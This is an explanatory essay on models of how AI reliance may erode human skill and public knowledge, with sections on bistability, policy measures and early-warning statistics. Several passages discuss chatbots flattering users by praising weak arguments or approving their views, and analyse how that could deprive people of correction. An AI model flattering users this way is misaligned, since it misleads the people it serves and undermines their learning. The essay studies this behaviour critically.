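Even someone who loses no skill by using AI may stop contributing to what others know. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how accurate advice could destroy the general knowledge that makes the advice useful. In the model, the AI does not flatter its users, and they understand exactly how good it is.

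In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge that helps everyone, such as how a programming language works, and specific knowledge of one person's case, such as why her program keeps crashing. A programmer who investigates the crash learns something about both, and what she learns about the language benefits the whole community. But she investigates only to fix her own program, because her contribution to the community's knowledge is too small to make any difference to her.

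In the simplest version, her chance of success is

*G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*).

*X* is how precisely the community knows the general facts, and *Y* is how precisely she knows her own case. The function *G* converts precision into the chance of a good enough guess. Her effort and the AI both add to *Y*. Since *G* rises more slowly as precision increases, her effort improves her chances less when the AI is already good. Because the two chances multiply, her effort also helps less when general knowledge is poor.

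The stock of general knowledge grows with everybody's effort and shrinks as the world changes and facts go out of date. Better AI reduces that effort, so the stock shrinks, which makes effort less worthwhile and reduces it further.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, *ε*, which measures how sharply people cut their effort when the return to it falls. The critical value is 4, at which a 1 per cent fall in the return reduces effort by about 4 per cent. When little general knowledge is left, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*². The chance *G*(*X*) is proportional to the square root of *X*, so the effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to the power *ε*/2, and the two exponents are equal when *ε* is 4.

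Halving the stock, *X*, reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity is 6, people's effort is proportional to *X*³, so it falls to an eighth, and a small enough stock keeps shrinking. If the elasticity is 2, people's effort falls only by half, so a small stock grows again.

Better AI lowers general knowledge smoothly when the elasticity is below 4, but above 4 there can be two stable states, one rich in general knowledge and one with none. As AI becomes more accurate, the community needs a larger stock of general knowledge to avoid collapse, and beyond a critical accuracy the rich state disappears, which makes this a fold driven by AI accuracy. Making AI less accurate after a collapse would not undo it, because people with no general knowledge have no reason to make an effort. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator suppress AI advice until knowledge recovers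 and then cap its accuracy, but this works only if enough knowledge remains at the start.

In the model, sharing knowledge more widely always helps, but with strongly diminishing returns. A very large community has to square the number of people who pool their knowledge to double the AI accuracy it can withstand.

### How far the model applies

Nobody knows whether the elasticity is above 4 in any real community. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) calls this the model's pivotal unknown and points out that professional norms, curiosity and institutional duties could all sustain effort when AI makes it less rewarding. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of medicine, where compulsory years of training stop effort from falling very far. Public forums may be more fragile, because people who answer strangers' questions for pleasure have no such obligation.

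The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is already wrong in mathematics and parts of programming, where a computer can check whether a new result is correct. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some general knowledge by itself, the model's state with no general knowledge becomes one with a little, but better personal advice still discourages human effort.

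Acemoglu and colleagues make a more questionable assumption, that specific knowledge has no value without general knowledge. Their example is a doctor who sees the symptoms but does not understand the disease. Yet a patient who knows no medicine can follow a correct prescription and get well. If AI advice works for people who don't understand it, losing general knowledge would harm their decisions less, although they would be worse at noticing bad advice.

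People in the model also live for only one period and are all alike. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that adding them would change its results on stability. Older people who learned before AI could keep teaching for decades. This might prevent a collapse or only delay it, depending on whether young people still learn enough to replace them.

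The best-known sign of such a loss comes from Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, where questions fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi accept that this fits the model, but they note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. Knowledge there could still help colleagues, but outsiders could not read or correct it.

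Even if people's knowledge reaches AI models, how the models learn from it matters. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model an AI that pools what people believe and passes the result back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, almost no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Systems trained on local or specialised knowledge improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system worsens it on at least one subject.

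### When AI builds skill

AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports an experiment with 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Scores rose by 17 per cent with ChatGPT's worked solutions and by less than 2 per cent without help. Hints written by human tutors did not produce reliably different gains from ChatGPT's. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) reports that AI mentoring helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning when the AI was not allowed to give answers. Frigerio and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned from AI explanations if they still had to make the decision themselves. AI recommendations also improved people's decisions at the time, but people learned less from them.

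The design of an AI system can weaken or even reverse the disuse loop, but people may not choose the helpful design. Liu and colleagues' participants were free to ask for hints, but most asked for answers. That is understandable, since they were doing a paid online task and had no reason to learn. Students with an exam ahead might choose differently. Bastani and colleagues' students did not have the same choice, because the tutor version restricted what they could get from it.

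It is also unclear whether harm or benefit builds up over time. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026) found no reliable difference between short and long periods of use. This does not support the idea that harm steadily accumulates, but a comparison between different studies could easily miss such an effect.

People may also put the time they save to good use. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which customer-support workers, especially the less experienced ones, resolved problems faster with AI. If such workers moved on to harder problems and shared what they learned, public knowledge might even grow. Kallel and El Louadi consider this a potential refutation of the collapse model. But the productivity studies they cite measure what workers and firms gain, not the effect on public knowledge.

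The sameness of AI output may also limit reliance on it. In a short-story experiment by Doshi and Hauser that Frigerio and colleagues describe, AI improved the ratings of individual stories, particularly those by less creative writers, but made the stories more alike. As more writers use AI, those who want to stand out have a reason to work without it. This incentive would be weak for the judgements at issue in sycophantic dependence, because someone who asks a chatbot whether a quarrel was their fault does not mind if others get the same answer.

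### Flattery and missing corrections

People learn little from practice if they never find out when they are wrong. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution. People working alone made more mistakes and so saw more corrections, which may partly explain why they did better at the end.

A flattering chatbot could deprive people of correction even when they do the work themselves. A student who writes her own essay gets the practice, but if the chatbot praises a weak argument, she may see no reason to fix it. People practice less when a chatbot does the work for them, and flattery could make their remaining practice less useful.

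Flattery could also erode public knowledge. The collapse model assumes that people know how accurate their AI is. But Cheng and colleagues found that approval made people trust a chatbot more, and if that trust leads them to overrate its advice, they might cut their own effort more than its accuracy justifies. The community would then lose general knowledge without getting the better decisions that partly offset the loss in the model. People who are used to praise may also be less willing to post questions where strangers will bluntly correct them.

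Praise might weaken the disuse loop in one respect. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who let AI do their work never discover what they are capable of. If they underestimate themselves, they have another reason to ask for help. Someone who believes a chatbot's praise of her talent may be more willing to write her next essay alone, even if she judges its quality badly.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on manipulation by AI (including sycophancy), people handing over their thinking to AI, and feedback loops between people and AI. It concludes that these probably amplify one another. The rule-discovery experiment by Batista and Griffiths supports part of this more directly, since it suggests that a lack of contradiction can hinder learning within a single session. But the participants were looking for an unfamiliar rule and had no established skill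 to lose.

If the heaviest users of flattering AI had the weakest skills, that would not prove that flattery weakens skill. Liu and colleagues regard both sycophancy and the loss of skill as results of optimising AI for immediate satisfaction. A product designed to please is likely to agree with its users and also to do their work for them immediately. Its most frequent users would then get the most praise and the least practice, even if the praise did not harm their skills.

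## When these feedbacks produce two stable states

In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, a comparison between a few numbers determines whether the loop between disuse and reliance outweighs what counteracts it. Like similar models, it leaves out flattery, but it shows what flattery would have to change to affect the result.

### Two ways to work

In the model, many people do the same kind of task, such as writing code or making a professional judgement. Each of them works either alone or with AI. Working alone earns a person

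*b*ₕ*s*,

where *s* is their skill, which can reach 1 at most, and *b*ₕ is the value of a fully skilled person's work. Working with AI earns

*b*ₐ − *cx*.

Here *b*ₐ is the value of AI-assisted work while it is still rare, and *x* is the share of people who use AI. The crowding penalty, *c*, is the value AI-assisted work loses by becoming more alike as everybody adopts AI. A user's skill does not affect this payoff.

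Skill rises towards 1 in people who work alone and sinks towards a floor, *η*, in people who use AI. Average skill changes at the rate

*ε*[1 − (1 − *η*)*x* − *s*],

where *ε* is the speed at which skill adapts. If the share of AI users stays at *x*, average skill settles at 1 − (1 − *η*)*x*. With a floor of zero, a population in which 30 per cent use AI ends up with an average skill of 0.7.

From time to time, people compare their earnings with those of someone picked at random, and the more that person earns, the more likely they are to copy them. A few people switch for no particular reason, at a rate *m*. In the simplest version, which gives everyone who works alone the population's average skill, the share of AI users changes at the rate

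*x*(1 − *x*)(*b*ₐ − *cx* − *b*ₕ*s*) + *m*(1 − 2*x*).

The second bracket is the advantage of AI over working alone. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) appears because people can only copy someone who works differently, and they seldom meet such a person when nearly everyone works the same way. The last term is random switching, which pushes the population towards an even split. People choose whom to copy by what others earn, which may not be what they would earn themselves. For example, an AI user who copies a skilled colleague starts out with their own weakened skill.

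### Skill loss against crowding

Once skill has settled, the advantage of AI is

*b*ₐ − *b*ₕ + *Γx*, with *Γ* = *b*ₕ(1 − *η*) − *c*.

As AI use rises from nobody to everybody, unaided work loses *b*ₕ(1 − *η*) in value and AI-assisted work loses *c*. If unaided work loses more, *Γ* is positive, and AI looks better as more people use it.

In the main example of Frigerio and colleagues, *b*ₕ is 1, *η* is 0 and *c* is 0.25, so *Γ* is 0.75. Suppose *b*ₐ is 0.6. If nobody uses AI, everyone has full skill and earns 1, so they have no reason to switch. If everyone uses AI, crowding cuts their earnings to 0.35, but anyone who went back to working alone would at first earn nothing because they would have no skill left. Both situations sustain themselves, although people earn almost three times as much in the one without AI. Once skills have adjusted, AI use shrinks if it is below about 53 per cent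 and grows if it is above.

Now suppose that crowding is much stronger, with *c* at 1.25. People lose skill exactly as before, but *Γ* is −0.25, so each new user makes AI less attractive. If *b*ₐ is 1.1, the population settles at about 40 per cent AI users whatever share it starts with, so it has no tipping point despite the skill loss.

Random switching also works against the loop. Two stable states exist for some value of *b*ₐ only if *Γ* is greater than 8*m*. The 8 is the lowest value of 1/*x*² + 1/(1 − *x*)², reached at an even split. This expression measures how strongly random switching steadies the population at each share *x*. Frigerio and colleagues set *m* at 0.002, so *Γ* only has to exceed 0.016.

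The condition is exact only if crowding grows in proportion to AI use. If it grows with the square of AI use, two stable states can exist even when *Γ* is zero. For instance, when *c* is 1 and *b*ₐ is 0.85, the share of people using AI can stay near zero or at about four in five.

### Up and down the loop

If AI improves slowly in the main example, nearly everyone works alone and stays in practice while *b*ₐ is low. Only about 0.5 per cent of people use AI when *b*ₐ is 0.6, and about 2.5 per cent when it is 0.9. Use reaches about 5 per cent just before the fold, which is near 0.925. Past the fold, people switch to AI at random faster than imitation draws them back to working alone, skill falls, and AI use rises above 99 per cent.

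If AI gets worse again or becomes more expensive, *b*ₐ falls. At 0.9 and at 0.6, nearly everyone still uses AI, because the few who work alone have too little skill to be worth copying. About 95 per cent still use it at the other fold, near 0.325. Use collapses and skill recovers only when *b*ₐ falls below that point.

Because *b*ₕ is 1, these values compare AI-assisted work with the work of a fully skilled expert. This population tips into dependence when AI-assisted work is worth about 92 per cent of an expert's, and returns to independence only when it is worth less than a third. The values are illustrative and do not describe any real population.

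### People who keep practising

The simplest version exaggerates the loop. People who work alone have been practising, so they are better than the population's average, and their work loses less value as others take up AI. How much less depends on *ρ*, the speed at which skills adapt divided by the speed at which people change how they work. The loop's net strength becomes

*b*ₕ(1 − *η*)/(1 + *ρ*) − *c*.

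If *ρ* is 1, this falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and the folds move to about 0.79 and 0.96, which shrinks the range with two stable states from 0.60 to 0.17. The range disappears when *ρ* reaches about 2.76. Simulations of 4,000 people, each with their own skill, agree well with these results.

Frigerio and colleagues point out that *ρ* can be measured as about 0.69 times the persistence of people's choices, divided by the half-life of an unpractised skill. Persistence means how long someone's current choice helps to predict their later ones. Krakauer estimated a half-life of about 48 days for cognitive skills from a meta-analysis of skill decay. With that figure, *ρ* is 1 if choices persist for about ten weeks, and the two states merge into one if choices persist for a little over six months.

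So stubborn habits, surprisingly, make a whole population less likely to get stuck in dependence on AI. They split people into two camps, and the camp that never uses AI stays skilled enough to be worth copying. But the split also creates a wide gap in skill between the camps.

### Getting back

Lambiotte analyses the return in a closely related model, where fully skilled work is again worth 1 and the floor is zero. Without crowding or random switching, a population of experts adopts AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1, no matter how quickly skill erodes.

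Returning from dependence on AI is harder. Suppose one person gives up AI in a population that has lost its skill. This holdout earns nothing at first, improves with practice, and may go back to AI at any time. Others may copy the holdout, and they also earn nothing at first. The population returns only if each holdout converts, on average, more than one other person before going back to AI. Lambiotte proves that this happens exactly when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, exceeds the payoff from AI.

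Whether a population can return therefore depends on how fast people relearn. If skills adapt in about the time people take to reconsider their choice five times, the payoff from AI has to fall below 0.32 for the population to return. If people relearn twice as fast, it only has to fall below 0.49. The speed of erosion doesn't change the points of adoption and return, because holdouts start with no skill however fast they lost it. But it does affect how easily a population tips between those points. When AI-assisted work is worth 0.6, the dividing line is at 71 per cent AI users if skill erodes slowly, 59 per cent if it erodes twice as fast and 48 per cent if it erodes four times as fast. These figures assume that skills have already adjusted to how people work.

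Lambiotte used simulations to test how long a temporary advantage for AI must last to have a permanent effect. In each simulation, 10,000 people started out mostly working alone, and the value of AI-assisted work rose from 0.6 to 1.2 for a while before returning to 0.6. When the increase lasted 15 units of time, none of 20 simulated populations stayed with AI afterwards. When it lasted 16 units, 30 per cent did, and at 17 units all of them did. A person reconsiders once per unit on average, so 16 units are about four months if people reconsider weekly.

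The four-month figure depends heavily on how much real time each unit of the simulation is assumed to represent. Skills in the simulation adapt over five units, so if their half-life were 48 days, 16 units would be about seven months. The advantage had to last 37 units when erosion was a quarter as fast, and about 24 when fewer people switched at random. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, so the four months only illustrate that duration matters.

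### Other sources of two stable states

The feedback loop in these two models depends on copying, whereas Krakauer's model needs only one user and one tool. The user's competence grows with the steps of a task they do themselves and decays with the steps they hand over to the tool. Two stable states arise because the temptation to hand over steps rises steeply once competence falls below a certain level. The driver is the tool's availability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the folds are near 0.38 and 0.87. At an availability of 0.6, competence can settle at either 0.99 or 0.19, depending on the user's history.

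A well-trained user stays competent until availability reaches about 0.87, but someone who never learned the task becomes dependent at about 0.38. Prior learning helps only if the tool is transparent enough, meaning that users can rebuild enough of its workings in their own minds, as they can with a map but not with satellite navigation. If a tool is too opaque, the competent state does not exist, even for skilled users. Krakauer classes language models as transparent or opaque depending on whether users reconstruct and check the answers or simply accept them. A chatbot that tells a user they were blameless in a quarrel gives them little to reconstruct.

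Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, finds two stable states in a model where people do not choose how much AI to use. They arise because Battu assumes that a weak skill is disproportionately hard to rebuild, for example when the mentors and routines that supported it have gone. If that assumption is far enough from true, recovery is smooth. Even if it holds, the range of capacity levels from which a population cannot recover may be small. In Battu's main example, a population that still had more than about 5 per cent of its full capacity would recover once AI was withdrawn.

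The models therefore differ in what keeps people dependent. In those by Frigerio and colleagues and by Lambiotte, anyone who stopped using AI would recover their skill at the usual speed, but few stay away long enough. In Battu's, people may be unable to recover even if they stay away. Better rewards for unaided work might persuade people to stay away for long enough, but those who cannot recover by themselves need teaching.

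*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026), by Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, compares AI use to an infection. In this analogy, people move between not using AI, using it and being persistently dependent on it. Social transmission, recovery and collective reinforcement can together produce tipping points and lock-in. The paper proposes "cognitive immunization", which means slowing transmission and making it easier to stop.

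The number of models with two stable states is not evidence that societies have them, because each modeler assumes a reinforcing loop and then works out when it is strong enough to produce two stable states.

### The threshold near 0.85

In simulations by Park and colleagues, human skill collapses when AI reaches about 85 per cent of expert human ability. People in the model delegate more if AI is better than they are and if others delegate, and their learning builds on the skill they already have.

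The threshold comes from simulations of 100 people in which chance plays a part. In the model's equations alone, the skilled state remains stable until AI matches a fully skilled person. In the simulations, average skill ended above 0.80 as long as AI's ability was below 0.80, but it fell to 0.59 at an AI ability of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. Park and colleagues place the threshold where average skill falls most steeply, and under other assumptions it ranges from 0.82 to 0.92.

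A curve can be steep without having a fold. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the steepest change to locate a threshold in how much thinking people hand over to AI. But its equations have only one resting point for any given amount, so if people handed over less, the system would return along the same path.

Park and colleagues' equations have two stable states, but complete dependence is stable even if the AI is useless, because everyone keeps delegating as long as everyone else does. The model therefore has no second fold at which a society stops depending on AI as it gets worse, which is hard to believe if the AI doesn't work.

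Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the existence of two stable states or a threshold. Even the support for the rates is weak, because they fitted each of the four rates to a single observed decline. They then tested the model on mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. The model accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with only three fitted numbers.

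This close fit provides very little evidence about AI, because it uses the share of people online to measure delegation, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. The average score across the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that runs the survey, fell from 500 to 472, and 17 of those 28 points were lost between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes the pandemic. Park and colleagues accept that the data cannot establish a cause. Scores also differ far more between countries than they change over time, so a model can fit well mainly by getting each country's level about right.

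A more basic problem is that the fit leaves out the feedback loop. Park and colleagues took internet use as given and fitted only the equation for skill, which has a single stable state for any fixed level of delegation. Two stable states appear only when falling skill also makes people delegate more, and the fit to school scores does not test that step.

### Where flattery could enter

Flattery could be added to the equations of Frigerio and colleagues in several places. None of the papers adds it, so the resulting numbers illustrate a possibility and are not research findings.

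The simplest way to add flattery to the model is to assume it makes AI seem more valuable than it is. People in the model copy whoever earns more, but judgements about a quarrel bring no visible earnings. Others see only that a friend was pleased with the advice. If flattery adds a fixed 0.1 to the apparent value of AI, both folds move down by 0.1, to about 0.225 and 0.825. People would take up AI sooner and give it up later, but the gap between the folds would not widen.

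The effect is different if flattery grows as AI spreads, for instance because companies tune their models to please a growing public. If the bonus rises from 0 to 0.1 as AI use goes from nobody to everybody, it cancels part of the crowding cost and strengthens the loop. The upper fold stays near 0.92, but the lower one drops from 0.325 to about 0.23. Such flattery would hardly hasten the shift but would make it harder to reverse. There is little sign of such growth so far, and users seem to gain little from extra flattery, so even a fixed bonus may be small.

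Praise that made people overrate their own unaided judgement would weaken the loop. If the work of someone with no skill left seemed to be worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the lower fold would rise to about 0.61. People who went back to doing their own arithmetic would practise, see their mistakes and recover, but those who went back to handling personal quarrels on their own might go on judging badly. Falling AI use would look like a recovery even if nobody's judgement had improved.

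Finally, flattery could make people less likely to switch back. If it only prevented random departures from AI, the effect would be modest, because the lower fold would fall only to about 0.25 even with no such departures. Flattery could matter more if it made talking to other people seem harder, as Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest, and so drove holdouts back to the chatbot before they had regained much skill. That would make Lambiotte's point of return harder to reach, and so would flattery that slowed relearning by depriving people of correction.

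The kind of task may matter more than any of this. Crowding may be close to zero for personal judgements, which do not need to be original. Without crowding, the folds in the simplest version lie near 0.09 and 0.91. If *ρ* is 1, they lie near 0.56 and 0.94, a range still more than twice as wide as the one Frigerio and colleagues found with crowding. Personal judgements could therefore be more prone to lock-in than essays or designs, whether or not the AI flatters anyone.

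### Which measures move which fold

When random switching is rare, the upper fold lies a little below *b*ₕ and the lower fold a little above *b*ₕ*η* + *c*. A measure that makes the first shift less likely may therefore have no effect on the return, and vice versa. The table combines the results of Frigerio and colleagues with those of Lambiotte, whose thresholds have the same role as the folds.

| Measure | Point at which people shift to AI | Point at which they return |
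|---|---|---|
| Reward skilled unaided work more | Rises almost as much as the reward | Hardly moves if AI users keep no skill |
| Design AI so that users keep more of their skill | Hardly moves | Rises strongly |
| Reward originality | Hardly moves | Rises |
| Make AI output more varied | Hardly moves | Falls, so returning gets harder |
| Help people relearn faster | Does not move | Rises, from 0.32 to 0.49 if the speed doubles |
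| Slow the loss of skill without stopping it | Does not move | Does not move, but a temporary advantage must last longer to lock people in |

The two entries about keeping skill are easy to confuse. A tutor that only slows the decline leaves both folds where they were, because people still eventually lose all their skill, but one that stops the decline partway raises the lower fold. In the main example, the two folds merge if AI users keep about 73 per cent of full skill, or about 47 per cent if *ρ* is 1. An experiment lasting a few weeks could not distinguish the two kinds of tutor.

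Reducing flattery would raise both folds if flattery acts as a fixed bonus, and mainly the lower one if it grows with use.

Compulsory practice also helps in simulations by Park and colleagues. With AI at 0.90, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and doing two fifths raised it to 0.53. Krakauer advises teaching learners the skill first and bringing in the tool afterwards.

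### What a single stable state would look like

If only one stable state exists, a population's past eventually stops mattering. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning comparable schools or offices either to build up skill without AI first or to rely on it heavily first. Afterwards, all of them would get the same AI at the same price and choose freely how much to use it. If the two groups converged in AI use and unaided skill, there would be only one stable state under those conditions. If the groups stayed apart long after skills had had time to adjust, that would be evidence for two.

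The test has to assign people by group, because in most of these models people get stuck by copying one another. It also has to last long enough for unpractised skills to decay. A year is a reasonable minimum for skills with a half-life of 48 days, which lose more than 99 per cent of their original advantage over the floor in that time if people stop practising them. Finally, the test has to cover several levels of price or quality, because two stable states may exist at only some of them. In the main example, they exist when *b*ₐ is between 0.325 and 0.925, so two groups tested only at 0.2 or 1 would converge.

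Convergence would sometimes be bad news. In an extension of Krakauer's model, the two states merge once a skill becomes hard enough to acquire and maintain. Competence then declines smoothly as the tool becomes more available, and at every level of availability it is lower than in the old competent state. Such a society would have no tipping point, but it would also have no highly competent state to return to.

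## How a system near a tipping point can give warning

In the main example of Frigerio and colleagues, only about 5 per cent of people use AI just before the fold, so a survey of AI use would cause little alarm. A warning would have to come from critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from disturbances as it nears a fold. In theory, this slowing can be detected in ordinary records even if nobody disturbs the system on purpose.

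### Why recovery slows down

Suppose that something pushes a system a small distance *y* away from its stable state. As long as *y* is small, the system moves back at a speed proportional to it:

d*y*/d*t* = −*λy*.

Here *λ* is the recovery rate. The disturbance therefore shrinks as

*y*(*t*) = *y*₀ exp(−*λt*),

where *y*₀ is the size of the initial push. After a time of 1/*λ*, 37 per cent of the push is left, and this is the recovery time.

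The simplest equation with a fold shows why *λ* falls to zero there. Let the state *x* change at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *h* − *x*²,

where *h* is the driver's distance from the fold. While *h* is positive, the system has a stable state at √*h* and an unstable one at −√*h*. In the picture of a ball in a landscape, these are the bottom of the valley and the top of the hill. A small push away from the bottom shrinks at the rate *λ* = 2√*h*. As the driver approaches the fold, the two points move together. They meet when *h* is zero, and *λ* is then zero as well.

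In this equation the distance from the valley bottom to the hilltop is also 2√*h*, so the recovery rate indicates how large a push the system could survive. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues point out in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that very small test disturbances are enough to measure this rate, so nobody has to risk a collapse to assess the system's resilience.

The square root also means that much of the slowing comes late. When the driver has covered three quarters of the way to the fold, recovery takes only twice as long as at the start. With 1 per cent of the way left, it takes ten times as long. Scheffer and colleagues are more optimistic about timing, reporting that in various models slowing starts far from the fold and continues smoothly. They also report that any continuous model approaching a fold must show slowing.

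*Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Watson, 2019) describes systems in which a changing driver narrows the valley and steepens its walls. These systems recover faster before the shift, so signals based on slow recovery change as they would if the system were becoming more stable.

### What random shocks reveal

Outages, exam seasons and news stories about chatbots disturb people's habits all the time, and a long record of these small disturbances contains information about how quickly those habits recover. Such a record is useful because it would be hard to switch off AI across a whole society and time the recovery directly.

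Suppose that researchers measure the state at regular intervals of length Δ*t* while random shocks of a steady typical size keep arriving. Each deviation from the stable state is then what remains of the last one plus a new shock:

next deviation = *φ* × present deviation + shock, with *φ* = exp(−*λ*Δ*t*).

The factor *φ* is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between successive measurements. If the system recovers fast, *φ* is near zero, and this week's value is a weak predictor of next week's. As *λ* falls to zero, *φ* rises to 1.

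The variance rises too, because old shocks linger and new ones add to them. If *V* is the variance of the deviations and *s*² that of the shocks, then *V* = *φ*²*V* + *s*², which gives

*V* = *s*²/(1 − *φ*²).

If shocks of strength *σ* arrive continuously, the variance becomes *σ*²/(2*λ*). Doubling the recovery time from 10 weeks to 20 doubles the variance and raises the weekly autocorrelation from about 0.90 to 0.95.

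It helps to track both variance and autocorrelation because other things can change one without the other. If outages became more severe, the variance of AI use would rise, but the autocorrelation would not, because people would return to their habits as quickly as before. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) suggests using this difference to avoid false alarms. Random measurement errors lower the measured autocorrelation. If half of the variation in a weekly test score were due to chance errors in the test, a true autocorrelation of 0.95 would appear as 0.475.

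### Flickering, lopsided records and neighbours

Strong shocks can push a system back and forth between two states several times before it settles in the new one. This is called flickering, and it makes measurements cluster around two values instead of one. A school might flicker if its pupils did most of their own work in one term, relied on AI for nearly everything in the next, and then went back to doing their own work. Dakos and colleagues caution that flickering is not strictly an early warning, since the system has already changed state more than once.

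Variance can mislead when a system flickers. Dakos and colleagues simulated a grazed resource, such as grass, that flickered between plentiful and depleted. Over 10,000 time steps, its standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then fell, because by then the resource was nearly always depleted. Someone who watched only the last part of the record would have seen the variation fall just as the shift was becoming permanent.

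The skewness, or lopsidedness, of a system's fluctuations can also change. The ground is flatter on the side towards the hilltop, so a system that strays that way takes longer to come back, and its record develops a longer tail towards the other state. This would be hard to interpret for the share of people who use AI when few do, because a share near zero has little room to fall and is likely to be lopsided anyway.

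The remaining signal comes from comparing places or groups rather than points in time. If the members of a system influence one another, as neighbouring patches of vegetation do, they tend to become more alike near a threshold. Scheffer and colleagues say this could also happen with people's attitudes, which depend on those of their peers. In the model of Frigerio and colleagues, people copy one another, so AI use in offices or classes that are in contact might start to rise and fall together. But it would also do so if a popular new chatbot reached all of them in the same week. Scheffer and colleagues stress that no single spatial pattern appears before every kind of transition, so one has to know what kind of system it is to interpret the pattern.

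### From a record to a warning

To show how researchers look for these signals, Dakos and colleagues simulated a second grazed resource that did not flicker. They raised the grazing rate slowly over 1,000 time steps, and the resource collapsed at about step 970. They then analysed only the measurements from before the collapse.

The measurements must be evenly spaced and frequent enough to show the system recovering from a disturbance. Researchers often fill gaps by interpolation, which can artificially raise autocorrelation because each interpolated value resembles its neighbours. For example, if a monthly survey of AI use missed every third month and the gaps were filled this way, the resulting data would have a higher autocorrelation than the true series.

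The first step in the analysis is to remove the trend. If AI use rises steadily, the autocorrelation is high however fast people recover from disturbances, because high values follow high values. School holidays have a similar effect because they impose a regular rhythm. Dakos and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the data and kept only the deviations from it. But when the curve followed the simulated data too closely, it also removed the slow swings that were supposed to give the warning, and the standard deviation could then appear to fall before the collapse.

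The second step is to choose a window, a stretch of the record that slides forward one measurement at a time. Dakos and colleagues used half the record, or 485 points. A short window gives erratic estimates. A longer window makes them steadier, but it mixes recent measurements with old ones and can hide a rise that only begins near the end.

The researcher then computes the autocorrelation, standard deviation and skewness in each window and checks whether they rise. Kendall's *τ*, a common measure of trend, is 1 if every later value is higher than every earlier one and −1 if every later value is lower. In the simulation, *τ* was 0.94 for the autocorrelation.

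A number this high is weaker evidence than it looks, because each move of the window replaces only one of its 485 points. Neighbouring estimates are therefore almost identical and can drift upwards for a long time by chance. The last step is to compare the trend with simulated series in which nothing is approaching a fold. Dakos and colleagues generated 1,000 of these, with the same kind of memory as the original but with constant statistical properties. Only about one in a thousand showed a rise in autocorrelation as strong as the original's. About 7 per cent showed as strong a trend in standard deviation, and the original's trend in skewness was no stronger than expected by chance. Only one of the three signals was therefore clear, even though the series had 970 evenly spaced points and the collapse was certain to come.

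Dakos and colleagues repeated the analysis with windows from a quarter to three quarters of the record's length and with many degrees of smoothing. This check matters because a researcher who tries dozens of combinations and reports only the one with the steepest trend can produce a warning from data that contain little evidence of one.

Choosing which records to study can have the same effect. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) considers systems that collapse purely by chance, with no fold approaching. Just before such a collapse, a run of shocks carries the system far from its stable state. If this excursion fills much of the window, both the autocorrelation and the variance rise. A study of only those schools that ended up depending on AI could therefore find apparent warnings in their records, even if the schools had tipped by chance. The study has to include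 schools that did not tip for comparison.

### Recovery in the model of skill and AI use

The recovery times below show how much warning the imaginary population modelled by Frigerio and colleagues would give. Frigerio and colleagues did not publish these times, which are newly calculated from their equations. They apply to the simplest version of the model, with skill adapting at a rate of 0.05 per unit of time.

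Suppose that a small disturbance shifts the share of AI users by *u* and average skill by *v*, starting from the state in which few people use AI. The shifts then change at the rates

d*u*/d*t* = −*ku* − *x*(1 − *x*)*v*

d*v*/d*t* = −0.05*u* − 0.05*v*.

The number *k* is the rate at which AI use would return to normal if skill stayed fixed, and *x* is the normal share of AI users. The two equations pull on each other, since extra AI use lowers skill and lower skill encourages AI use. Together they give two recovery rates, which are the solutions *r* of

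*r*² − (*k* + 0.05)*r* + 0.05[*k* − *x*(1 − *x*)] = 0.

When the value of AI-assisted work, *b*ₐ, is 0.6, *k* is 0.398 and *x*(1 − *x*) is 0.005. The two recovery rates are then 0.398 and 0.049, and the smaller one gives the longest recovery time, 1/0.049, or about 20 units. At the fold, *k* has fallen to *x*(1 − *x*), so the last term is zero and the smaller recovery rate is too.

| Value of AI-assisted work, *b*ₐ | Normal share using AI | Share above which use keeps growing | Slowest recovery time | Recovery time of AI use alone |
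|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5% | 53% | 20.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.0% | 26% | 21.5 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 11% | 33.3 | 12.5 |
| 0.92 | 3.7% | 7% | 74.9 | 24 |

The third column gives the shares for the case where skills have adjusted to how people work. The last column gives how long a disturbance takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its initial size if it changes AI use but not skill.

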